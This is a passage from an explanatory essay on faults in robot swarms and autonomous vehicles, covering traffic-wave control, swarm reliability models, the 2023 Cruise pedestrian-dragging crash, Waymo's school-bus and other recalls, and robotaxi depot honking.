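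On a ring, a wave passes through the same cars again and again. If each of 21 drivers amplified it by 8%, as in the earlier example, it would grow almost fivefold on each circuit, and the last car would have to remove four fifths of it to stop the growth. Doubling that car's time gap to three seconds under the standard rule would remove only 13%. A car can do far better by holding the average speed and letting the gap in front of it open and close. If the speed of the car ahead varies by 2 metres per second either way at 0.2 radians per second, the gap varies by 2 / 0.2 = 10 metres either way, so ten spare metres are enough to absorb the whole oscillation.

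Giving every 20 cars an extra ten metres of road would lower a lane's capacity by only about 1% at 100 kilometres an hour. The Hungarian tests also suggest that a few cautious cars can have little effect on capacity. On the hilly track, setting one or two cars in the middle of the line to the longest gap greatly reduced the loss of flow after a disturbance. At the higher speeds, these mixed lines carried more traffic while speeding up than lines with only short or only long gaps.

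On a motorway, unlike on the ring, other drivers can move into the gap. In 2022 the CIRCLES project therefore tested 100 controlled cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where roadside cameras tracked every vehicle. It was the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway at the time. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single controlled car in one of the four lanes reduced the oscillations and the differences in speed between vehicles. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, other cars in the fleet used a controller trained by trial and error, which also improved the flow and reduced stop-and-go waves.

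These results are encouraging because the surrounding drivers were ordinary commuters who could change lanes. They are also harder to interpret than those from the ring, because motorway traffic changes from minute to minute and researchers cannot rerun the same morning without the controlled car. Smoother speed is also not a measure of how many vehicles the lane carried. To measure the loss of capacity, researchers would have to compare the flow over many days with and without such cars, and count how often other drivers filled the gap.

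## Robot swarms with a few faulty members

One faulty robot can hold back a whole swarm. A robot swarm is a group of simple, usually identical robots with no leader. Each robot responds only to what it senses around it and to signals it receives from nearby. Engineers have proposed using swarms to contain oil spills and search collapsed buildings, partly because a group with so many spare members should keep working when a few break down. In *Safety in Numbers* (2006), Winfield and Nembrini noted that researchers often made this claim but less often supported it with experiments or theory.

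### How a swarm stays together

In *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini describe a swarm that stays together by radio contact. Each robot drives straight ahead and regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours, the robots within radio range. It has no information about its own position or any other robot's. When it stops receiving broadcasts from a neighbour, R, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours still list R as a neighbour. If the count is at or below a threshold *β*, usually 2 or 3, the robot makes a U-turn. When its number of neighbours rises again, it picks a new direction at random.

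Suppose *β* is 2 and a robot loses contact with R while four other neighbours are in range. If three of them are still in contact with R, the robots in this part of the swarm are well connected, and the robot drives on. If only two are, it may be drifting off the edge, so it turns back towards where it last had contact. The rule doesn't refer to the swarm as a whole, but the robots stay together even on an open plain. Because the new directions are random, one can forecast that a particular robot will be somewhere in the group in ten minutes, but not exactly where.

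A small addition makes the swarm move towards an object or a beacon. A robot that senses the beacon sets its *β* to infinity, so it turns back whenever it loses any neighbour. Because robots that sense the beacon then move differently from those that don't, the swarm drifts towards it.

The drift is easier to understand in a later version of the rule, described in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013). It ran on ten e-pucks, small teaching robots, which used infrared light instead of radio. A robot that had not had to avoid another robot for 2.5 seconds turned towards its estimate of the swarm's centre. Robots on the side nearest the beacon blocked its light from the rest, and these lit robots kept slightly further from their neighbours than the others did. A robot at the front has most of its neighbours behind it, so keeping a larger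 distance moves it a little towards the beacon. This shifts the swarm's centre forward, and the robots behind then turn towards it.

An e-puck's beacon sensor registers only whether the beacon is lighting it, so one robot cannot detect which direction the beacon is in, and neither can a group of two or three. In the experiments, groups moved toward the beacon only when they had five or more robots.

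### The robot that anchors the swarm

The 2006 analysis used the standard engineering method of listing every fault that a single robot can have and working out how each one affects the group. Winfield and his co-authors considered six faults and five things the swarm has to do: stay together, keep its radio network connected, move to an object, avoid obstacles and surround the object.

| Fault in one robot | Effect on the swarm |
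|---|---|
| Motors | the robot anchors the swarm |
| Radio | the robot gets lost and wanders about |
| Avoidance sensors | the robot may hit obstacles or the object |
| Object sensor | none |
| Control system | the robot gets lost or anchors the swarm |
| Everything at once | none, apart from the loss of the robot |

Of the 30 combinations of fault and task, 15 had no effect on the swarm and nine had a minor one. The other six caused anchoring, which Winfield and colleagues considered by far the most serious effect.

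A robot that fails completely disrupts the swarm least, because it stops broadcasting. Its neighbours lose contact with it once, then drive round it like any other obstacle. A robot with failed motors but a working radio keeps broadcasting, so the robots around it still count it as a neighbour. When the swarm starts to move off, they lose contact with it, and the rule makes many of them turn back. Those that sense the beacon turn back every time, because their *β* is infinite. The robots are following the rule exactly, but the rule doesn't test whether a neighbour can move.

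This qualitative analysis identified the dangerous fault but did not measure how long an anchored swarm would stay stuck or how often it would break free.

### Does a larger swarm fail less often?

If the robots were simply spares for one another, a larger swarm would always be more reliable. With *N* robots that each fail independently with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability *p*ᴺ, which soon becomes negligible. But one surviving robot cannot find the beacon, and a partly failed robot does more harm than a missing one. Winfield and colleagues therefore tried a formula that treats the two kinds of failure separately:

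*R* = (1 − *p*₁)ᴺ − *p*₆ᴺ

*R* is the swarm's reliability, *p*₁ is the probability that a robot's motors fail while its radio works, and *p*₆ is the probability that it fails completely. The first term is the probability that no robot anchors the swarm. The second term subtracts the probability that every robot has failed completely. With *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₆ = 0.1, the most reliable swarm has only three or four robots.

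The first term shows why adding robots can make a swarm less reliable. If each robot has an independent 1% chance of an anchoring fault, the probability that no robot has one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, in a swarm of 10 and about 0.37 in a swarm of 100.

The formula counts every anchored swarm as a failure, which is too pessimistic if some pull free. To measure how often this happens, Bjerknes and Winfield deliberately made one or two of their ten e-pucks fail and timed how long the rest took to leave the faulty robots behind, with ten runs for each kind of failure. The baseline in the table is the time the swarm would need to pass a robot that did not slow it down.

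| Faulty robots | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s |
| One dead | 387 s |
| Two dead | 453 s |
| One with failed motors | 879 s |
| Two with failed motors | 1,279 s |

The extra minute for one dead robot is small compared with the variation between runs, so it may not be a real delay, but the delay from one robot with failed motors is clear. With two such robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones. The average escape time of 1,279 seconds probably understates the problem, because it cannot include runs in which the swarm never got away.

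Bjerknes and Winfield then worked out what would happen in larger swarms. They used a model in which a swarm of *N* robots works as long as at least *k* of them do:

*P* = Σ (*N* choose *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *N*, where *q* = exp(−*t*/*M*)

*M* is the average time before a robot fails, and *q* is the probability that a robot is still working after a time *t*. The model sets *M* at eight hours, based on a two-year study of 13 robots by other researchers. In the simplest use of the model, *k* is 5, the smallest number of robots that can find the beacon. A swarm of ten then has a reliability of more than 0.99 after 100 minutes, but only 0.84 after four hours and 0.29 after eight. The swarm moves 12.4 centimetres a minute, so it travels just over 12 metres in 100 minutes.

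This calculation leaves out anchoring. To include it, they set *k* at 90% of the swarm, because the ten e-pucks always got away from one robot with failed motors but often couldn't get away from two. They set *t* to the time the swarm needs to get away. The swarm's diameter grows with √*N*, and its speed falls with √*N*. On average, the swarm has to travel half its diameter to leave a broken robot behind, so *t* is proportional to *N*. The measured time for ten robots was 879 seconds, which makes *t* 87.9 seconds per robot.

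A swarm of 40 therefore needs almost an hour. On average, 4.6 of its robots fail in that time, and it can cope with only four. Its reliability is about 0.5, compared with 0.97 for a swarm of 10 and 0.89 for a swarm of 20. A swarm of 100 would almost certainly stop. If the robots' average time to failure rises from 8 to 24 hours, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grows from 20 robots to 70.

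These numbers are rough. The model treats every failure as the worst kind, although many would be harmless, and it applies a threshold measured with ten robots to swarms of any size. On the other hand, the e-pucks' battery connectors may have made them less reliable than the eight-hour figure suggests. Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledged that the true reliability at a given size might be higher or lower. Their broader conclusion, that swarms do not automatically become more reliable as they grow, depends less on the numbers because one counterexample is enough to establish it. They limited this conclusion to tasks that need teamwork. If each robot can do the job alone, as in picking up litter, a breakdown mostly slows the work.

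### Finding the faulty robot

Their remedy was to have the robots detect and deal with failures among their neighbours, much as an immune system does. Other researchers had already shown that robots flashing in synchrony, like fireflies, could identify dead robots and drag them away. A robot with a partial fault is harder to identify because most of what it does looks normal. In *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Millard (2016) likewise held that adding robots could not solve the problem of partial failures.

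In the radio swarm, a robot that detected its own motor failure could switch off its radio, which would turn the most harmful fault in the table into the least harmful. But the robot would have to detect that it isn't moving, for example by measuring whether its wheels turn, and many swarm robots are too cheap to carry the extra sensors.

Many faults develop gradually, so *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes servicing robots before they fail. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as reacting to faults after they occurred. Early servicing can't help with a motor that fails without warning.

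### A thousand Kilobots

In 2014, Radhika Nagpal's group at Harvard had 1,024 small robots called Kilobots arrange themselves into shapes on a table. If each robot had a 1% chance of a serious fault, the chance that all of them were free of serious faults would be about one in 30,000, so the designers had to plan for faults.

A Kilobot is about three centimetres across and moves by vibrating, too imprecisely to travel far on its own. It can exchange infrared messages with robots up to ten centimetres away and estimate the sender's distance, but not its direction, from the strength of a message. The robots started in a tightly packed group, all with the same fixed program, which included a picture of the finished shape. Somebody placed four specially programmed "seed" robots beside the group to mark where the shape should begin.

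The robots on the outside of the group moved first. Each waited for a random time, so that they did not all set off together, and then crept along the edge of the group to the seeds. There it calculated its position from its distances to at least three robots whose positions were already known. Once inside the shape, it kept following the edge of the robots already in place. It stopped permanently when it was about to leave the shape or reached a stationary robot in the same layer. The shape therefore filled up layer by layer.

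The designers proved that, with some restrictions, the program forms any shape without holes if the robots behave ideally. Real Kilobots drift, misjudge distances and miss messages, and in a group of a thousand that runs for hours, even rare faults will occur. One robot with a stuck motor could block the edge for every robot behind it and halt the group, as in a deadlock.

The program therefore made the robots use their neighbours to check themselves, since a Kilobot has no other way of noticing that it is stuck or has been pushed. When a Kilobot moves along the edge, its distances to the stationary robots should change. If they stay the same, it is stuck, and it restarts its motors or signals the others to go round it. If a stationary robot's distances to its neighbours change, something has pushed it, and it recalculates its position.

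The full swarm formed two shapes, each in about 12 hours. Smaller groups also completed every shape in 11 further experiments, and nobody had to step in during any of the runs. The shapes were accurate, but small errors by individual robots added up and could slightly warp a whole figure, and poor packing left gaps. When about 100 robots built the same rectangle ten times, the accuracy was similar each time, but the arrangement of the robots inside it varied considerably.

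An observer with the program could therefore predict the outline, but not which robot would end up where. The idealised models also did not predict the traffic jams that formed behind slow robots. Passing robots knocked into the starting group and pushed out sharp corners, which caused more collisions and made the group's edge increasingly jagged. In *Autonomous robots* (2014), a Harvard news release, Nagpal said that simulations had limits, and that the real Kilobots had helped her team learn to recognise and prevent failures at this scale.

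This success is consistent with Bjerknes and Winfield, who called for the active fault handling that the Kilobots had. The task was also less vulnerable to motor failures. Once a Kilobot has reached its place, it only needs to stay there and send messages, so a motor failure does no harm, whereas a swarm that has to keep travelling needs working motors throughout.

### Forecasting the behaviour of a group

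Designers of large swarms can write equations for the average number of robots in each state. Suppose that each second, every robot in radio contact with the swarm has a 5% chance of losing contact and turning back, and every returning robot has a 20% chance of rejoining. As many robots leave as rejoin when 5% of those in contact equals 20% of those returning, so on average one fifth of the swarm is returning. If the robots lose and regain contact independently, the number returning in a swarm of 100 is usually between 12 and 28. In a swarm of ten, it often varies from zero to four, so the average is less informative.

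Averages can also hide rare faults. If each robot in a swarm of 100 has a 1% chance of an anchoring fault, swarms average one such fault, but 37% have none and 26% have two or more.

Simulation can show the whole range of outcomes that one fixed rule produces under different conditions. *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (Vega, Mattson and colleagues, 2025) used it to map these outcomes, much as a chemist's phase diagram shows when water is ice, liquid or steam. Each simulated robot always drives forward, turning one way if it detects another robot in the cone of view in front of it and the other way if it doesn't. This rule produced six kinds of group behaviour, depending on the number of robots, their speed and the width of the cone. These included circling steadily in a ring, colliding and clumping together, and splitting into several groups.

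The researchers ran ten simulations for every combination of settings and recorded how often a stable ring formed. They counted the group as a ring only if the robots kept moving and the robot furthest from the centre was less than 1% further away than the nearest. When they varied only the number of robots and the width of the cone, the ring appeared in a narrow band of combinations.

They then tried settings from within the band on real wheeled robots. Six robots formed a ring, as the simulation predicted. It also predicted a stable ring for seven, but the real one gradually broke apart. A different rule, under which a robot backs away from any robot it detects and otherwise turns on the spot, spread eight robots out evenly in every trial. Such a map is most useful to a builder whose settings are well away from its boundaries, because small differences between simulated and real robots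 can shift those boundaries.

A model checker, like the one used on the rescue robot's program, can cover every possible run rather than a sample, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the swarm. If each robot can be in one of five states, ten robots have almost ten million joint states and 20 have about 95 trillion. If the size of the swarm is left unspecified, some questions about it are undecidable. Winfield and colleagues had begun by writing the radio swarm's behaviour in temporal logic, a precise notation for statements about what happens over time. More recently, many researchers who work on individual robots have shifted from checking a finished model to generating a controller that meets the specification with a known probability, according to the survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025). That probability applies to the model, so its accuracy for a real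 robot depends on how well the model represents slipping wheels and failing motors.

Designers can also have a computer search for a rule. They usually give it a score to maximise, but it may find a rule that scores well without doing what they wanted. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (Kraus and Kuckling, 2026) used demonstrations instead. A person directed three simulated robots for 51 seconds, and a program then trained two neural networks against each other. One network controlled the robots, while the other was trained to distinguish their group behaviour from the demonstration, using measures such as average speed and distance from the centre of the group.

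The learned rules often produced behavior that was similar to the demonstrations but not the same. When the person gathered the robots quickly and then left them standing, the robots were still for most of the demonstration. The rule learned from it kept the robots mostly still, and they approached each other only slowly. One rule trained to spread the robots out appeared to gather them instead. In the hardest task, carrying virtual items between two areas, the robots moved fast but at random and delivered items only by accident.

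Kraus and Kuckling tested the rules for the other five tasks on three real TurtleBots. Except for the rule that gathered the robots instead of spreading them out, each rule produced behaviour that people could recognise as intended, but some of the scores changed. The main cause was a safety program that the simulation lacked. When a robot was about to hit something, the program overrode the learned rule and turned the robot on the spot until the way was clear. As a result, robots meant to gather stopped further apart, and robots meant to drive at full speed slowed down. Robots meant to hold a moderate speed did better than in simulation. Even a safety program that works perfectly can make a swarm's behaviour harder to forecast if the forecast leaves it out.

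*Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) lists other differences between its simulated and real e-pucks, including changing light, uneven friction, delayed messages and markers hidden from the camera. It used 8 to 48 simulated robots but only eight real ones. The other real-robot trials from 2025 and 2026 described here also used at most eight robots. These trials can test whether a rule works outside the simulator, but they are too small to show whether a few anchoring faults would stop a swarm of 40.

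## A robotaxi that pulled over after a crash, and other unlisted situations

A robot in working order can also do serious harm if its software mistakes one situation for another. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath because it was following its rule for a different kind of crash. In an investigation report released by Cruise (2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

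### Two collisions in three seconds

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour (35 km/h) without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

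The Cruise car's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, and the paths it forecast for them were consistent with a collision. But it used these forecasts only to check whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other. She landed about 6.5 metres in front of the Cruise car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software sent the command to brake half a second after she landed, and the car hit her at almost 19 miles per hour (30 km/h).

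Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman (2024) is more critical in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pointing out that the car kept accelerating while she was crossing its lane because the software predicted that she would be gone in time, although drivers in California are supposed to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

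Exponent's own figures support Koopman's view that the robotaxi could have stopped in time. They imply that it would have missed her if it had started braking at least 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so a computer that braked in response to the first collision would have had about two seconds to spare. A human driver needs two to three seconds just to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so Exponent is probably right about human drivers.

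### A rule for a different crash

After a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or made it pull over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. To locate the impact, the software used the last position it had calculated for the object. Just before the collision, the car's body hid most of the woman from its laser sensors, which detected only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the car.

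| Question | Software's answer | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the impact? | on the side | at the front |
| Where was the woman afterwards? | beside the car | under the car |
| Was the car already in a suitable place to stop? | no | yes, in the outermost lane |
| What should the car do? | pull over | make an emergency stop and stay there |

The software also stopped identifying the object as a person, but this made no difference, because after a crash it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The error in the third row mattered more: the car was already in the lane where the rule required it to stop, but its map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software did not accept the position. With either a correct map or a correct impact location, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

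The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Then, because it had misdiagnosed the collision, it dragged the woman some 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h), while her feet and lower legs were visible on one of its cameras. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it ended early because the wheels were turning at different speeds. The software engineer Dan Luu explains in his notes on the investigation that one wheel was spinning against her leg, and the car's systems wrongly registered this as a failed speed sensor. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her, and she survived with severe injuries.

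Pulling over would have been sensible after the side impact that the software had registered. When another vehicle or a cyclist hits the side of a car, nobody is likely to be under its wheels, and a car that stays in a traffic lane at night may be hit again from behind. Koopman also notes that stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic in well-publicised incidents, and he can imagine how criticism of those incidents might have led Cruise to design its cars to clear the road quickly.

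But the rule made no allowance for a wrong diagnosis. Suppose that pulling over immediately, rather than ten seconds later, is worth 1 point, and that dragging a person costs 100,000. If *q* is the probability that somebody is under the car, moving immediately is worthwhile only if

(1 − *q*) × 1 > *q* × 100,000

so *q* must be below about one in 100,000. The points are invented, but any reasonable choice gives a very small *q*. Software that has just hit an unidentified object cannot be that sure.

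A short wait would also have given remote staff time to see what had happened. Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them later reported that you could "see and hear the bumps". *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Exponent similarly said that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

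The car was trying to reach a stopped position that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman warns that the name is misleading, because the industry standard only requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and another action may be safer. He thinks a car should not move after such a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath.

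### The repair and the miles needed to find the fault

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed the part that detects collisions and selects the response. It said that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. Cruise didn't explain in the recall report how the new software distinguishes the two kinds of crash, or whether it waits for a person's approval in doubtful cases. A correction for a pedestrian lying low in front of the car would address this accident, but might not address one in which the sensors lose track of somebody behind a rear wheel.

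Cruise estimated that without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. If such events happen independently at this rate, the chance of at least one in five million miles is between 5% and 39%, so a company could easily drive that far without discovering the fault. A fleet that covers two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would encounter an equally rare fault every 5 to 50 weeks on average.

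There is little evidence of how well the repair worked. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, after officials accused the company of failing to tell them about the dragging. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet. It put the new software in its supervised test cars, but it had ceased operations by the time the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists this as one reason for closing the case.

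### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Waymo has also corrected its self-driving cars' rules after they failed in particular situations. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving round such a bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 similar cases. In one, a pupil had just crossed in front of the Waymo and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus.

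Atlanta's schools counted six cases, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Nobody was injured in either city.

The cars could recognise the buses, and in the cases covered by the recall they first slowed down or stopped. They then drove on because of a second rule. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could calculate that the car might be in the bus's way, and the car then drove on to clear the road.

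It is reasonable to require a car to stop for children and not to obstruct a bus that is trying to leave. But the software mistakenly let the second rule override the first while the bus was deliberately stopped with its lights flashing. The rules conflicted as they do in Asimov's stories, although here the designers could find the cause in the software and remove it.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilkins (2025) in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, but he gave no figures for the cars or for human drivers.

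The violations continued. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that by 1 December, Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions at least five violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The two accounts may use different dates for the repair, since the corrected software first appeared on 5 November but did not reach every car until the 17th.

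Austin's schools asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, but the company refused. Agreeing would have changed the cars' operating conditions instead of the rule they followed. Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service a day, but its cars could not have passed school buses during those hours, whatever errors remained in their software.

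### Did the repair work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

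The regulator's finding means that the repair didn't eliminate the fault or that a different fault has the same effect, but not necessarily that the cars got worse. The repaired software had been in use for almost a year when the query opened, while most of the earlier cases came from a few months in autumn 2025. If the cars passed 25 buses in those months and 30 in the following year, most incidents would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than half. People may also have reported more cases once they knew about the problem.

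Waymo's answer has similar weaknesses. The months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car receives a citation only if somebody notices the violation and acts on it. Even if the cars have stopped passing buses since March, a later update may be responsible rather than the one in the recall.

The useful figure would be violations per hundred encounters with a stopped school bus, before and after each update. Waymo could estimate the number of encounters from its cars' records, and cameras on the buses could provide an independent check. The same figure for human drivers would test Peña's claim. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that NHTSA is also looking for the causes of the later cases, and that the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is running its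 own investigation.

### Floods, closed lanes and people who direct traffic

Each new rule has to work alongside the existing ones. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Most pairs never conflict, but engineers have to find the ones that do. The school-bus fault came from one pair. Where a learned network makes some of the choices, as in a modern robotaxi, engineers may have no list of rules to compare, and then they have to retest the whole system after each change.

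In spring 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could enter flooded roads. It is hard to write a rule for water because cameras and lasers mostly detect its surface, and a shallow puddle can look much like a deep flood. If a car stops at every sheet of water, it will block streets whenever it rains heavily, but to drive through only the shallow ones, it needs a way to estimate the depth. Closing an area to the cars during a flood warning removes the need for this estimate, but doesn't help when a street floods before anyone issues a warning. It is also hard to tell whether such a repair has worked after only a few dry months.

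A recall in November 2026 concerned closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct the traffic. Waymo had already issued a recall in June for a fault that let cars enter closed work zones, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report. It adds that in November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after cars had driven into closed sections. The report is brief and second-hand, and it doesn't date the freeway incidents. If any of them happened after the June update, a first repair had again failed to solve the problem.

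Temporary instructions override the ones a car normally follows. A row of cones can close a lane that the car's map shows as open, and a police officer's raised hand takes precedence over a green light. The car therefore has to identify who has the authority to direct it. If it obeys anyone who waves, pranksters can direct it as easily as the activists in San Francisco stopped cars with traffic cones. If it obeys only people in a recognised uniform, it may ignore a bystander warning drivers about a crash round the corner.

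A car can request help from remote staff when its software is uncertain. This works even in situations nobody has listed, as long as the software detects that something is unusual. The Cruise car's software classified its crash as an ordinary side impact, and the waiting Waymos applied a rule about obstructing buses, so nothing triggered a request for help in either case. Remote staff can also become a bottleneck when many cars need them at once, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

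### Low crash rates and odd failures

Waymo usually responds to such incidents by citing its overall safety record. Besides the 91% reduction in serious-injury crashes mentioned earlier, it claims 80% fewer injury crashes of all kinds than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. The company calculated these figures itself, but NPR reports that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

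The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. A fair comparison of robotaxis and human drivers needs similar roads, similar times of day and the same definition of an injury crash, and people don't report every minor collision to the police. These problems could change a figure of 80%, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one situation, because a crash rate is an average over everything the cars do:

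overall rate = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + *f*₃*p*₃ + …

Here *f* is how often a situation occurs per mile and *p* is the probability that it ends in a crash. A rare situation has a small *f*, so it adds little to the total even if *p* is large.

In a made-up example, human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of them beside a stopped school bus. A robotaxi fleet covers the same distance with 80% fewer crashes everywhere else, but three times as many beside school buses. It has 19.8 + 3 = 22.8 crashes, or 77% fewer than the human drivers. The school bus crashes lower the overall reduction by only three percentage points, even though the robotaxis are three times as dangerous as human drivers when children are getting off a bus. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars really have more injury crashes near school buses than human drivers do.

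The school-bus violations do not affect the injury rate, because nobody was hurt. The rate does include a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child who had come out from behind a parked vehicle near a school. According to Albeu, the car braked sharply before the impact and the child had minor injuries. A human driver might have hit the child harder, so this crash may be an example of the cars' strengths, whereas the school-bus violations revealed a fault in the rule.

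The two kinds of evidence are useful for different decisions. A city that wants fewer injuries on its roads should give a lot of weight to the average, and if the independent analyses are right, it has good reason to allow the cars. A school district deciding whether the cars may drive past its buses at 7:30 in the morning needs the failure rate for that situation, which it cannot calculate from the average.

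### Taking orders at an emergency scene

Emergency scenes combine most of these difficulties, since roads are closed, people give orders with hand signals and vehicles stop in odd places. Cruise's cars had caused conflict with San Francisco's emergency services before October 2023. Koopman describes numerous incidents in which the cars got in the way, and a collision with a fire truck that injured a passenger. After that collision, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to reduce its operations.

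On the night of the dragging, responders used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman. A bystander had called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors had also called.

Assembly Bill 1777, a California law passed in 2024, requires operators of driverless cars to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and fit each car with a two-way voice link from July 2026. If officials send an electronic message marking off an area, the operator has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

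This reduces the need for software that can recognise every kind of emergency, because people who already know about one can tell the cars to keep away. It should help firefighters who need a clear street, but it comes too late for decisions in the first moments after a crash, before any official has arrived. The Cruise car, for example, started moving again less than two seconds after it hit the woman.

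## A fleet in which every car follows the same rule

A rule that works for one robotaxi among human drivers can cause problems when the vehicles around it run the same program. This happened in 2024 at a rented parking lot in San Francisco where Waymo's cars waited and recharged between rides. The cars honked at one another, often in the early hours, and woke people in the apartment buildings next door. The honking began on 28 July, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*.

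### Honking at four in the morning

Waymo had recently added a feature that made a car honk if another vehicle reversed too close to it. CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* quotes the company as saying that the feature helped to avoid low-speed collisions and worked well in the city, but that it had not expected the feature to operate so often in its own lots. The reversing vehicle in the lot was nearly always another Waymo, whereas on a street it usually has a human driver who can hear the horn and brake. Waymo told residents that its cars did not recognise each other as Waymos, NBC Bay Area reports, so each one honked as it would at a human driver.

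Digital Trends reported that whenever a car backed into a space, the cars already nearby started to honk. One resident remembered a couple of honks at first, then more as more cars arrived. The rule makes this increase likely. If each arriving car sets off one in ten of the cars already in the lot, for example, ten arrivals produce four or five honks in total, 20 produce 19, and 40 produce 78. Doubling the number of cars roughly quadruples the honking, so a trial with three or four cars would barely have revealed the problem.

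Waymo changed the software in August, and the change seemed to stop the honking inside the lot, according to a Verge article reproduced by techyes. But on the first night, several cars missed the lot and drove into a cul-de-sac beside it, where they queued and set off another chain of reversing and honking. Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived next door and livestreamed the lot, noticed that the noise got worse when cars bunched up or the queue reached the street.

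On 19 August, Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, joined the livestream to apologise. *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess* (Pena, 2024) reports that Waymo had made at least two changes by then, and that Tung said the previous night had been quiet. One quiet night is weak evidence that the changes worked, since the honking had already returned once. Waymo also said it would like a feature that lets its cars identify each other. That would deal with the cause in any lot or street, whereas a change for one lot has to be repeated wherever the cars gather.

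### The blackout of December 2025

Sixteen months later, Waymo's cars in San Francisco got in one another's way because they all depended on the same remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. The cars' rule was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then they take turns. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

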